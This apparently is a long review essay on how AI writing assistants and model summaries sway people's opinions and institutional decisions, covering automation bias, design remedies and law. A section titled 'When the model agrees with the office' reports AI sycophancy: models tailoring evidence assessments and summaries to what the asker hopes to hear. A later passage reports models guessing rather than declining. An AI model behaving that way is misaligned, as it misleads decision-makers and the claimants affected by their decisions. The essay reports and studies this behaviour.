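Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) began the experimental work on this question in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The rest had an assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

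People who wrote with an assistant that took a side on social media were about twice as likely to argue that side as people who wrote alone. They wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words, so they had not simply let the assistant write for them. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The effect on opinions was small by the usual statistical standards (0.22 of a standard deviation), but the writing task took about six minutes.

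Few people noticed that the assistant's suggestions favored one side. Even among people who disagreed with the assistant, only 30% said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 10% of those who agreed with it.

A larger follow-up, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026), confirmed the effect and tested warnings in two experiments with 2,582 people. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the design.

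In the first experiment, people wrote about standardised tests in schools. On a five-point scale, those who wrote with a slanted assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than those who wrote alone. Another group read the model's arguments as a list before writing, and their views moved less, so writing alongside the suggestions seems to have had an effect beyond the information in them. About 30% of the people with an assistant accepted none of its words, and their views shifted too. This is surprising because Jakesch and colleagues had found that people who disagreed with an assistant accepted less from it.

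The second experiment measured people's opinions weeks before assigning them to write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The views of those who wrote with an AI assistant moved towards its side, while the views of those who wrote without one did not. The researchers warned some participants before writing, and others afterwards, that the assistant was biased, but neither warning reduced the shift. Roughly three-quarters of those with AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

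Interviews help explain why people don't notice an assistant's influence. For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people about replays of their own writing sessions and analysed logs from 1,291 sessions. Suggestions often arrived before writers had worked out their own ideas, so they spent their time judging the assistant's ideas and building on those they agreed with. A topic was more likely to appear in an essay if the assistant had raised it, even after the researchers accounted for text the writer had accepted directly. The writers still felt in full control because they could always edit the result, and supporters of human review rely on this same power to edit.

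All of these assistants were deliberately and strongly slanted, and the questions had no correct answer. Experts writing about their own field may be harder to sway. The researchers measured opinions shortly after the task, so the shift may fade. But even a shift that lasts a few minutes could affect a claim if the caseworker decides it while drafting the letter.

The experiment closest to an institutional decision was about hiring. In *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations*, Liu, Lee and Bai (2026) gave 672 Americans equally strong résumés from "Jennifer" and "John", two applicants for a financial analyst job. Participants then wrote an evaluation of each applicant from memory, using an assistant that suggested short phrases. The phrases for John were always neutral, while those for Jennifer were neutral, stressed warmth ("friendly and approachable") or stressed competence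 ("confident in financial analysis").

When the phrases were neutral or warm, participants offered Jennifer a lower salary than John. When the phrases were about competence, the gap disappeared and more people said they would trust her to lead a difficult project, but participants were also less keen to work with her. The choice of whom to hire did not change significantly, and John remained the favourite in every group. The participants were not hiring for a real job, and with roughly 220 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a shift of ten percentage points. It may also be easier to influence a judgment of degree, such as a salary, than a choice between two options. If so, a slanted draft might affect the length of a prison sentence or the size of an award more than the verdict or the eligibility decision.

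Drafts can also change how certain the author seems. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 2,939 people wrote paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI. Readers who did not know which paragraphs were written with AI found the writers more opinionated and more competent when they had used it. The writers objected to many of these distortions but, even when they knew about them, preferred the AI-assisted text. A caseworker who is only fairly sure of a refusal might approve a draft that sounds certain, and the claimant might then decide that an appeal is hopeless.

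### When the model agrees with the office

Jakesch and colleagues had to add a second hidden instruction to keep their assistant slanted, because the model started continuing the other side's argument when a participant argued firmly for it. Most office assistants have no such fixed slant and are more likely to produce text that agrees with whatever the user seems to think.

Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. It comes partly from training, because developers reward models for answers that people like, and people often like agreement. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too sycophantic.

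Sycophancy in a model can make an institution's assumption look like a finding. Suppose staff at the benefits office believe that back injuries usually heal within six months. The caseworker asks the model to summarise the warehouse worker's file "with attention to his recovery". The model writes something like the first summary, and she puts that in the file. Her supervisor sees a summary of the medical evidence that supports a refusal, but not the request that produced it. If twenty colleagues phrase the request the same way, their summaries will seem to confirm one another.

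Government officials already use chatbots in ways that could sway their decisions. In *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, a report for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Marsh (2026) cites an interview in which Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said he often used one for an hour or two a day to structure his thoughts. When AlgorithmWatch asked for his prompts, the ministry replied that he had not used AI chatbots in his role as minister. Outsiders therefore have little evidence of what officials type, and AlgorithmWatch had to write its own test prompts.

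In one test, the model played a policy analyst answering emails from two politicians' offices before a parliamentary hearing on AI regulation. Both emails asked what the evidence most strongly supported and requested an answer that acknowledged uncertainty. With medium confidence each time, the model told the office of Saskia Esken, of the centre-left SPD, that the evidence favoured strong regulation, and the office of Friedrich Merz, of the centre-right CDU, that it favoured caution about regulation.

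The change cannot be attributed to the names alone, because the emails also indicated what each reader hoped to hear. Esken's supported strong rules, while Merz's expressed concern about their cost. This hardly matters for a real briefing, because an official writing for a minister usually knows the minister's views and may well include them in the prompt. Some training materials for officials even recommend naming the intended reader.

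Another test changed only the stated source of an argument for nuclear power. The model rated the argument's strength at 0.78 out of 1 when the prompt attributed it to a Swiss university's economic institute, and at 0.58 when the prompt attributed it to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power. Many people would find the argument more persuasive if it came from an opponent, but the model treated the mismatch between the argument and the foundation's position as a reason for doubt. That mismatch would justify checking the attribution, but not giving the argument a lower rating for strength.

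Marsh describes these tests as small and preliminary. Similar changes to other prompts often had no effect of this kind, and the model sometimes pointed out that the user was asking it to support a particular view. The tests show that an assessment of evidence can depend on the reader, but not how often this happens.

Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, looked for a similar effect in real legal documents. They had models summarise 200 judgments of Switzerland's highest court for a judge, for a lawyer on either side, or for nobody in particular. Another model compared summaries by OpenAI's o1 with an expert's summary on a law blog and scored them for bias from 0 to 10, based on what they left out. Summaries for a judge averaged 6.48. The average was 0.15 points higher for a prosecutor and 0.48 points higher for a defence lawyer.

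A lawyer would want some of this, since the defence prompt asked for arguments that would help a client. The differences were also modest. The judge's score may be more worrying, because the prompt for the judge required impartiality and the summary still left out enough to score above 6. Length explains some of that, as o1's summaries for judges were shorter than the blog's. But length can't explain the defence lawyer's higher score in criminal cases, where the summaries for defence lawyers were much longer than those for judges.

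Professionals may not notice when a model is agreeing with them. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), 24 students who were new to machine learning tried to fix faulty programs, once with a chatbot that endorsed their mistaken ideas and once with one that corrected them. They kept more of their misconceptions with the agreeable chatbot and did significantly worse, yet 71% noticed no difference between the two. The gap was probably wider than between two ordinary products, because the researchers built one chatbot to agree and told the other which ideas were wrong. An experienced caseworker also has more knowledge to help catch a bad answer than these students had.

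*The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) found that when models decided cases under institutional rules, emotive stories affected them roughly 100 times less than such framing typically affects people. However, seven of the eight models reversed their decisions when given a simple instruction to do so. A claimant's moving letter may therefore influence a model less than one line in the office's standard prompt.

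There is also no neutral way of asking that works for every model. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on 67 cases of unruptured brain aneurysm, a bulge in an artery that doctors may treat or just monitor. Changing who was asking and how anxious they sounded affected each model differently, and no version of the question consistently brought the advice closer to the specialists' consensus. Marsh supports advising officials to try several prompts for the same task. This would at least show when the answer depends on how the question is asked, though a caseworker with sixty files is unlikely to do it for each one.

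### The experiment that is missing

In these studies, framing changed what shoppers said they would buy, and slanted suggestions changed the opinions of people writing short essays. None of the studies tested whether the framing of a summary or draft changes a real ruling, diagnosis or benefit award. Professionals might be less affected because they know the rules and can check the file, or more affected if they have ten minutes per case and rely on the summary instead of reading the file.

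A benefits office could use closed files to test whether summaries sway decisions. Researchers would prepare two summaries of each file, like the pair above, and have independent experts confirm that every sentence was accurate. They would then randomly give caseworkers one summary or the other, along with one-click access to the full file and the usual time limit. Another group would get only the file, and a fourth would get a colleague's summary, to show whether the model's summaries were any worse than these alternatives. The software would record who opened the file and which pages they read.

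Researchers can use this design without agreeing on the right decision. Because the facts and the rules are the same, any difference in awards beyond chance must come from the summaries. To have a good chance of detecting a fall in the award rate from 50% to 45%, the researchers would need about 1,560 independent decisions for each summary, and more if each caseworker decided many files.

Researchers could not ethically give deliberately slanted summaries to staff deciding real claims. But an office might be undecided between two reasonable summary formats, one that opens with the diagnosis and one that opens with what the claimant cannot do. It could assign the formats at random for a few months and compare the awards.

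## Whether training, design and legal duties keep decisions independent

If that comparison showed that the summary format changed who received benefits, the office would probably keep the assistant and try to make its caseworkers harder to sway. It could train them, change what the software shows them, or reward them for accuracy. The law may also require a person to check the output. These measures depend on reviewers catching the model's errors without rejecting its correct answers. Making reviewers more suspicious is not enough, since the caseworkers in Los Angeles already lost a lot by rejecting good advice.

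### Training

AI literacy courses teach how models fail, to help people judge when to be careful. The physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had taken a 20-hour course, which may have helped, but errors planted in the model's advice still lowered their scores.

In the JudgeGPT trial by Mehmood and colleagues, a course built around the tool changed judges' behaviour more than a general course did. Judges who took the JudgeGPT course used the tool about four times as much, and shifted from asking it open-ended legal questions towards having it improve and summarise text.

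That shift protects judgment without requiring anyone to get better at spotting errors. A judge who asks for a clearer version of her own paragraph can see at once whether the meaning has changed, but if she asks what the law says about a disputed inheritance, she has to research the question herself to check the answer. However, when use quadruples, the number of risky questions can rise even as their share falls. The researchers also planted no errors, so the trial can't show whether the trained judges would have caught any.

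Wilson and colleagues tried a much shorter exercise in their résumé-screening experiment, an implicit association test that takes about five minutes. People press keys to sort words and pictures linked to racial groups and to high or low status, and the software measures which pairings they sort faster. Employers use such tests in unconscious-bias training, on the theory that people who notice their own associations will correct for them. Some participants took the test before screening the résumés and others afterwards.

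Taking it first raised the selection of candidates who defied the stereotype by 13%. For high-status jobs, participants favoured Black or Hispanic men about 13 points more often. In the version with Asian candidates, the change was in low-status jobs, where participants favoured Asian men about 13 points less often. The overall pattern was statistically significant but none of the individual comparisons was, so 13% is a trend and not a firm estimate. Severely biased advice had a much larger effect, moving choices for high-status jobs by about 40 points.

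The results don't quite support Wilson and colleagues' conclusion that such tests can make people more resilient to biased AI, because the shift in people's choices did not detectably depend on what the AI had recommended. The test seems to have pushed people away from stereotypes in general. That helps when the AI favours White men for management jobs, but if the AI favours the other candidates, the same push would add to its bias. People's scores on the test did not predict their choices either, so the test may have worked mainly as a hint about what the researchers were studying.

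### Explanations and sources

Software designers have long hoped that if a program explains its answers, readers will reject the answers that have bad reasons. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues tested this with 308 US adults in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). Each person answered eight hard two-choice questions, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. A fictional model called Theta also answered each question and got half of them wrong. Its answers came with a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. The last column of this table is calculated from the other two.

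| What came with the answer | Followed a right answer | Followed a wrong answer | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

When answers came without explanations, people followed wrong ones more often than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Adding explanations made people follow both right and wrong answers more often.

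To produce the explanations, the researchers asked ChatGPT why the right answer was correct and then why the wrong answer was correct, and it wrote a plausible case each time. When no sources were given, participants rated the justification for right answers at 5.52 out of 7 and for wrong answers at 5.51. An explanation like this is an argument for the answer and need not reflect how the model reached it. It gives a reader who doesn't know the subject more reasons to agree but little help in finding an error, and she may also stop looking for one. Participants said they would ask a follow-up question 65% of the time when a wrong answer came without an explanation or sources, and 28% of the time when an explanation was added.

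Sources worked better. People followed right answers more often than wrong ones only when the answers came with sources. Yet 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When the model was wrong, those who clicked answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who ignored the links, although people who click may be more careful anyway. The links in this experiment were also real, relevant and mostly accurate. Sources that seem to support a wrong answer may do harm, as the dermatology study suggested.

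The best design depends on how often the model is right. In this experiment, where half the answers were wrong, showing sources alone did best. Compared with sources alone, an explanation alone scored 4.8 points higher when the answer was right and 14.6 points lower when it was wrong. If *p* is the share of answers that are right, the two designs tie when 4.8 × *p* = 14.6 × (1 − *p*), which gives a *p* of about 75%. Showing both sources and an explanation does better than sources alone once *p* exceeds about 57%. An office with an accurate model should therefore probably show both, which would produce more correct decisions overall but leave more errors uncaught.

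Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, which gave participants a clue to the error. For example, one of Theta's answers was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes it roughly half. Participants followed the answers with contradictory explanations 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. A model with more consistent explanations would give people fewer such clues.

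Explanations may help experts more than non-experts. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, with scans. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without a model, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. A radiologist can check each step against the scan, which a non-expert cannot do.

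But GPT-4 was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step, getting 80% of cases right compared with 75% when it gave the short answer. Radiologists who copied its answers would have gained five percentage points from that difference alone, so the explanations themselves may have added little. A format that listed five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, did not significantly improve on having no model.

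In *From Text to Trust*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model's explanations change how people use another program's advice. The 284 participants predicted either whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year or whether a defendant would reoffend. A simple statistical program recommended an answer, and some participants also saw GPT-4's explanations of how each fact in the profile might support it. The explanations did not significantly change accuracy, over-reliance or under-reliance, whether people saw them all at once or one at a time. With only 40 to 61 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

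GPT-4 had little chance of exposing the program's errors, though, because it was instructed to explain how the facts supported the recommendation. The instructions also described the study as "aimed at enhancing human trust in AI system advice". A caseworker who asks a model why a claim should be rejected gives it the same one-sided task.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues used software to choose which comments each person saw, and they report that this raised accuracy and reduced over-reliance. The software estimated the best answer by combining the program's recommendation with a forecast of what the person would have decided alone, then picked the comments most likely to move the person towards that answer. This may well produce better decisions, but it works by steering people, so it would not suit an office that wanted its caseworkers to judge for themselves.

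### Questions, warning lights and deciding first

Software can also interrupt people before they accept an output. These interruptions are called cognitive forcing functions, and checklists in aviation and medicine are older examples. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan and draft for five office writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before judging the draft, one group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to say what would happen if a step changed, a third had to do both, and a fourth did neither.

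People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and people who answered "what if" questions accepted the most. That difference was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from people who got no questions. The claim in the paper's abstract that the assumptions exercise "most effectively reduced overreliance" therefore overstates the result. In one of the paper's statistical models, which adjusts for differences among participants and tasks, the assumptions group had lower odds of judging the drafts accurately than the group with no questions.

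Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, although these had the worst results. An office that chose between the two by staff preference would probably have picked the wrong one. Ghosh and colleagues also cite earlier work by Buçinca and colleagues, where forcing people to think did reduce over-reliance, but people disliked the versions that worked best.

Warning people about a particular answer seems more promising than telling them to think harder in general. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, physicians saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and a traffic light and accuracy score for each recommendation. The score was the average of ratings by three other language models. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9). All the physicians had AI training,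 so the cues had a benefit beyond that of training.

The traffic light helps a doctor who can't check everything decide where to look. It depends on the other models not making the same mistakes as the first. The researchers had planted the errors in three of the six cases, and other models may catch planted errors more easily than ones a model makes by itself. Fox and colleagues found models particularly bad at noticing omissions, so a summary that left out the physiotherapist's note could easily get a green light.

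Many patients in the German eye-clinic experiments wanted the doctor to reach a view before looking at the AI's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested both orders with 70 US clinicians. Those who answered first scored 75% on written cases before seeing the AI's analysis and 82% after revising, though some of that gain may have come from taking a second look. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. The difference between 82% and 85% could be chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, the clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored about nine points higher.

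These results are only weak evidence against deciding before seeing the AI's answer. The AI alone scored higher than either group, so anchoring on it usually helped, and the researchers did not plant errors to test which order protected better against them. A caseworker who writes down her own view first also leaves a record of how often she changes her mind after seeing the model's answer, which offices otherwise lack.

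In the trial, clinicians who went first pasted their own diagnoses into the system, which was supposed to analyse the case independently, and the AI apparently anchored on those diagnoses. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician had gone first, and 3% of the time when the AI had. An office that wants an independent second opinion should therefore record the caseworker's view where the model can't access it.

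### Rewards and feedback

If rewards for accuracy work, they do so by making it worth the effort to check. A small payment and immediate feedback together roughly doubled the share of wrong answers that Shaw and Nave's participants rejected. That is a larger change than most of the design remedies achieved, but people still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. In Marcoccia and colleagues' film quiz, payments and penalties made people with AI only slightly more willing to say "I don't know".

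A benefits office would find the feedback harder to copy than the payment. It could add some closed files with known answers to each caseworker's queue, give a few of them faulty summaries, and tell the caseworker the same day what she had missed. Airports do something similar when they project images of fake weapons onto X-rays of real luggage. Managers would also learn from the results how many errors their reviewers catch, which they can't learn from signed decisions. A weekly target for the number of files cleared would undermine these measures.

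### What the law requires

European data protection law gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Since a December 2023 ruling by the EU Court of Justice, a human signature may not be enough to take a decision outside this rule. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that had only supplied a score to a bank, which then refused the loan. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time.

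If caseworkers almost always follow a model's recommendation to refuse benefits, that recommendation looks a lot like that score. An office's records of how often its staff depart from the model's recommendations could therefore become evidence against the office. The ruling is harder to apply to a summary, because it is hard to say how often decisions "followed" one.

The EU AI Act deals with human review more directly. Its list of high-risk uses includes assessing eligibility for public benefits, screening job applicants and helping judges to research and interpret facts and law. Suppliers must design systems for these uses so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias (which the Act names explicitly), interpret the output and reject or reverse it. Institutions that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence,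 training, authority and support.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments agreed that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed here, so benefits offices do not yet have to meet them. The Act also exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for an assessment, unless they profile people. A supplier could argue that a file-summarising tool qualifies. If regulators accepted that, the Act's oversight rules would not cover the influence of summaries on decisions, which reviewers find especially hard to notice.

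Knowing about automation bias is also weak protection by itself. The physicians with 20 hours of training presumably knew that models make mistakes. In the experiments on slanted writing assistants, telling people that the assistant was biased did not reduce its effect on their opinions.

American law varies by state. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, point out that the Texas law on AI, in force since January 2026, makes developers and users liable for discrimination only if they intended it. In the résumé experiment, severely biased advice changed whom people chose without anyone having to intend discrimination. An employer whose recruiters followed a biased tool's recommendations in good faith would probably not break the Texas law.

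California's privacy regulations come closer to defining a real review. They cover businesses that use automated tools for important decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education or health care. Human involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Businesses already using such tools have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The regulations do not cover government offices, so they would not help the warehouse worker.

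Courts have made their own rules for using AI. IPRI (2025), a policy institute in Islamabad, describes a March 2025 decision in which Pakistan's Supreme Court endorsed AI as a way to make courts more efficient but held that it must support judges and not replace them. In an earlier ruling, the Court had told judges using JudgeGPT to verify its references and preserve human oversight. In California, a rule in force since September 2025 requires courts that allow generative AI to adopt a policy on its use. The policy must require staff to take reasonable steps to verify AI material and correct errors. The state has issued only a recommended standard for judges' own work on deciding cases.

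This kind of verification should catch an invented precedent, which is a serious problem in courts. It is much less effective at catching a summary that omits the decisive fact but is accurate in every sentence.

### Time, information and the power to refuse

Wilson and Caliskan argue that rules calling for a human in the loop fall short because people can't reliably identify and correct an AI's bias. Their experiment supports this, but it doesn't show that human review is always useless. Laws that rely on human review assume that reviewers add their own judgment. Reviewers can't do that if they have no time to examine the case, no information except what the model gives them, or no real power to reject its advice. The experiments suggest that fixing some of these problems would help more than fixing others.

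The power to refuse an AI's advice is the easiest safeguard to write into law, and participants in these experiments generally had it. The résumé screeners could ignore the AI, and nobody punished Shaw and Nave's participants for rejecting ChatGPT's answers. Both groups still followed bad advice, so formal authority is not enough to keep decisions independent. People may defer even more in real offices, where a caseworker who overrules the model may have to explain herself to a manager.

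More time does not guarantee more checking either. Shaw and Nave's participants followed wrong answers about as often without a time limit as with one. But their puzzles took seconds to check. Even a careful caseworker can't check a summary of 140 pages in ten minutes, so she needs more time, even though some people won't use it to check.

Of these safeguards, giving people information independent of the assistant has the best support. Kim and colleagues' participants were more accurate when the assistant was wrong if they had sources, and the physicians did better when they had ratings from other models. The caseworkers in Los Angeles, who could not look up the policy during the experiment, did badly when the chatbot was wrong, even on easy questions. But information only helps people who look at it, and most of Kim and colleagues' participants never opened a link.

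To find out whether an office's staff really review the model's recommendations, a regulator could check how often caseworkers open the original file, how many planted errors they catch and what happens to them when they disagree with a recommendation. The regulator would learn little from a policy stating that staff may override the model. If caseworkers have to justify every refusal to follow the model but never have to justify agreeing with it, they have a good reason not to override it, even when the policy allows them to.

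## Whether experimental results carry over to working institutions

Few offices record how much their staff rely on assistants, so most of the evidence on reliance comes from experiments. In these, researchers write the cases, decide how often the model will be wrong, and usually see each participant for a single session. In an office, a caseworker may use the same assistant for years, alongside colleagues who use it too, and claimants can appeal against her decisions.

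Some of these differences between experiments and working offices probably make experimental results look worse than real life, but others may hide errors that a working office would make.

### How an experiment differs from a working day

A small experiment on breast imaging has most of these limits. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 15 invented cases to each of 20 doctors training in radiology. ChatGPT wrote the cases, and two experienced radiologists checked them. Each case described the scan findings in words and gave an AI estimate of cancer risk. About half of the estimates were deliberately wrong, by 33 to 80 percentage points.

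Early-stage trainees recommended the right next step, such as a biopsy, in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was correct and 45.3% when it was wrong. Advanced trainees did so in 90.7% and 89.3% of cases, so the wrong estimates hardly affected them.

An institution would soon stop using an assistant that was wrong half the time. Error rates as high as this one make assistants look more harmful on average than they are, but they may also make people look better at catching each error. Advanced trainees' median confidence in the estimates was 5 out of 5 when the estimates were right and 1 when they were wrong, and anyone who has just caught three bad estimates will check the fourth closely. A caseworker who has read two hundred good summaries in a row has had no such warning that the next one may be wrong.

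Planted errors can also be unusually easy to spot. The trainees read a wrong risk estimate beside a description of the findings that contradicted it. In the mammogram study, where radiologists had to interpret the images themselves, even the most experienced did much worse when the suggestion was wrong. There were only ten advanced trainees, and they may have resisted bad advice partly because somebody else had already described the scan for them.

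Errors are easier to notice in invented cases because these are tidier than real ones. But in real cases, professionals can make checks that may reveal an error. A doctor can examine the patient or order another test, and a caseworker can phone the physiotherapist. It is hard to know which difference matters more. The direction of the bias is clearer in studies of public trust, because people who read a story containing little besides the fact that a doctor used AI give that fact too much weight.

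Short experiments could overstate or understate how well staff use an assistant in the long run. After months of practice, a caseworker may learn that the assistant handles dates well and relapsing conditions badly, or she may get out of the habit of opening case files.

Experiments that leave out colleagues and appeals probably overstate the final harm, because other people catch some errors before or after a decision takes effect. These experiments also miss a source of inequality, since claimants with lawyers are more likely to get errors in their cases corrected.

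The lack of consequences in experiments probably exaggerates over-reliance too, since Shaw and Nave's participants rejected more wrong answers when they received money and feedback. But consequences can also increase reliance on the model if an office makes people justify only their disagreements with it.

There is no known correction for these biases combined, so researchers can't estimate the effect in a benefits office by reducing a laboratory result by a fixed fraction, such as a third.

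### A break-even point, and what it hides

An office can use the experimental results to calculate how often its model must be right to improve decisions on average, as with the chatbots for caseworkers in Los Angeles. Suppose caseworkers decide 60% of difficult claims correctly on their own. Correct advice raises that by 25 percentage points, to 85%, and wrong advice lowers it by 15, to 45%. The model then helps on average if it is right more than 15/(25 + 15), or 37.5%, of the time.

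If the office gives three times as much weight to a correct decision spoiled by bad advice as to a mistake prevented by good advice, the threshold rises to 45/70, so the model must be right about 64% of the time.

Most current assistants would clear either threshold easily. Suppose the model is right about 900 of the office's 1,000 claims in a month.

| Claims | Number | Decided correctly without the model | Decided correctly with the model |
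|---|---|---|---|
| Model's advice is right | 900 | 540 | 765 |
| Model's advice is wrong | 100 | 60 | 45 |
| All | 1,000 | 600 | 810 |

The office makes 210 more correct decisions overall, a large improvement. But suppose the 100 claims the model gets wrong all come from people with relapsing conditions, because the model misses the exception for them. Their chance of a correct decision falls from 60% to 45%, while everyone else's rises to 85%. Because 50 caseworkers share the work, each sees only about two of these claims a month and is unlikely to notice a pattern.

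Shared errors also make reconsideration less effective. When caseworkers work alone, a second one may remember an exception that the first forgot. If all 40 people whose relapsing-condition claims were wrongly decided asked a second caseworker to reconsider, she would correct 60% of the decisions and leave 16 wrong. With the model, 55 people start with a wrong decision, and the second caseworker sees the same bad advice, so she corrects only 45% of them and leaves about 30 wrong. The model therefore increases wrong first decisions by less than 40% but nearly doubles the number that remain wrong after reconsideration. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the two caseworkers share nothing except the advice.

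An advantage of shared errors is that an office can correct them together. Once somebody discovers that the model misses the exception, the supplier can fix it for all 50 caseworkers, which is much easier than correcting 50 people who each misremember a different rule.

The calculation also treats the 25 and the 15 as fixed, but people may rely on a model more as it improves. Suppose the office replaces a model that is right 80% of the time with one that is right 95% of the time, and caseworkers respond by checking less. Accuracy now rises to 95% when the advice is right and falls to 10% when it is wrong.

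| | Older model, more checking | Newer model, less checking |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations per 1,000 claims | 200 | 50 |
| Correct decisions lost to wrong advice | 30 | 25 |
| Overall accuracy | 77% | about 91% |
| Model accuracy needed to break even | 37.5% | 59% |

The change is good for claimants overall. However, the newer model makes a quarter as many errors and still turns nearly as many right decisions into wrong ones. The higher break-even point matters when something unusual happens, such as the government changing a rule. If the model were right on only half of the affected claims, it would have raised accuracy by 5 points under the old habits but would lower it by 7.5 points under the new ones.

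It is uncertain whether professionals relax in this way. The caseworkers in Los Angeles did not follow a good chatbot significantly more often than a bad one, but they had only 45 questions to learn the difference. An office would need months to find out, and it would have to keep testing its staff on known errors as the model improved.

### How often current models are wrong

Today's best systems do well in experiments. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) accompanied a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system. MAI-DxO has several simulated doctors propose diagnoses, then checks and debates them before answering. The system and human physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could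 consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

A doctor who is right on 36% of very hard cases has few correct answers that bad advice could make wrong. If she accepted everything the system suggested, her accuracy on these cases would more than double. Experiments in which half the advice is wrong therefore greatly overstate the average harm such a system would do on very hard cases.

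The study compared AI alone with physicians alone, so it can't show how accurate a physician would be with the system's help. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors using GPT-4 did far worse than GPT-4 alone. The comparison also put physicians at a disadvantage. Park (2026), in the Korean article *의사보다 낫네*, relays TechCrunch's criticism that the physicians were generalists, whereas a hospital would send cases this difficult to specialists or a team. The same article reports that the hard set contained 304 cases and that physicians without reference materials got only 22% right, which suggests that being able to look things up mattered. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish what happened to patients.

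High test scores have overstated models' practical ability before. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites systematic reviews in which models scored 84% to 93% on medical licensing exams and 45% to 69% on tasks closer to practice. In one experiment it describes, models' performance fell by an average of 39% when researchers turned multiple-choice questions into open ones. Those results come from older models, and MAI-DxO faced a more realistic test because it had to ask for information. But real patients may not remember facts that a simulated patient supplies on request, such as when the pain started.

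Accuracy also doesn't show how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy of any model on that test in November. At its maximum effort setting, however, it guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly, rather than declining to answer. In the firm's late-October tests, the rate was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The models ran at different effort settings, so small differences mean little, but the gap between 59% and 4% is large.

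Suppose an office can use one of two models. The first answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest (about 12) and declines the other 8. The second answers only 70 correctly, but guesses wrongly on 4% of the rest (about one) and declines the other 29. If right advice raises staff accuracy by 25 percentage points, wrong advice lowers it by 15 and a refusal has no effect, the first model raises average accuracy by 18.2 points and the second by 17.3. These gains are similar, but staff using the first model will receive about ten times as many wrong answers.

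An assistant that retrieves the relevant rules before answering should need to guess less often than these models did. An office could check whether its own assistant guesses by asking it questions that the rulebook doesn't answer.

### Two court orders from July 2025

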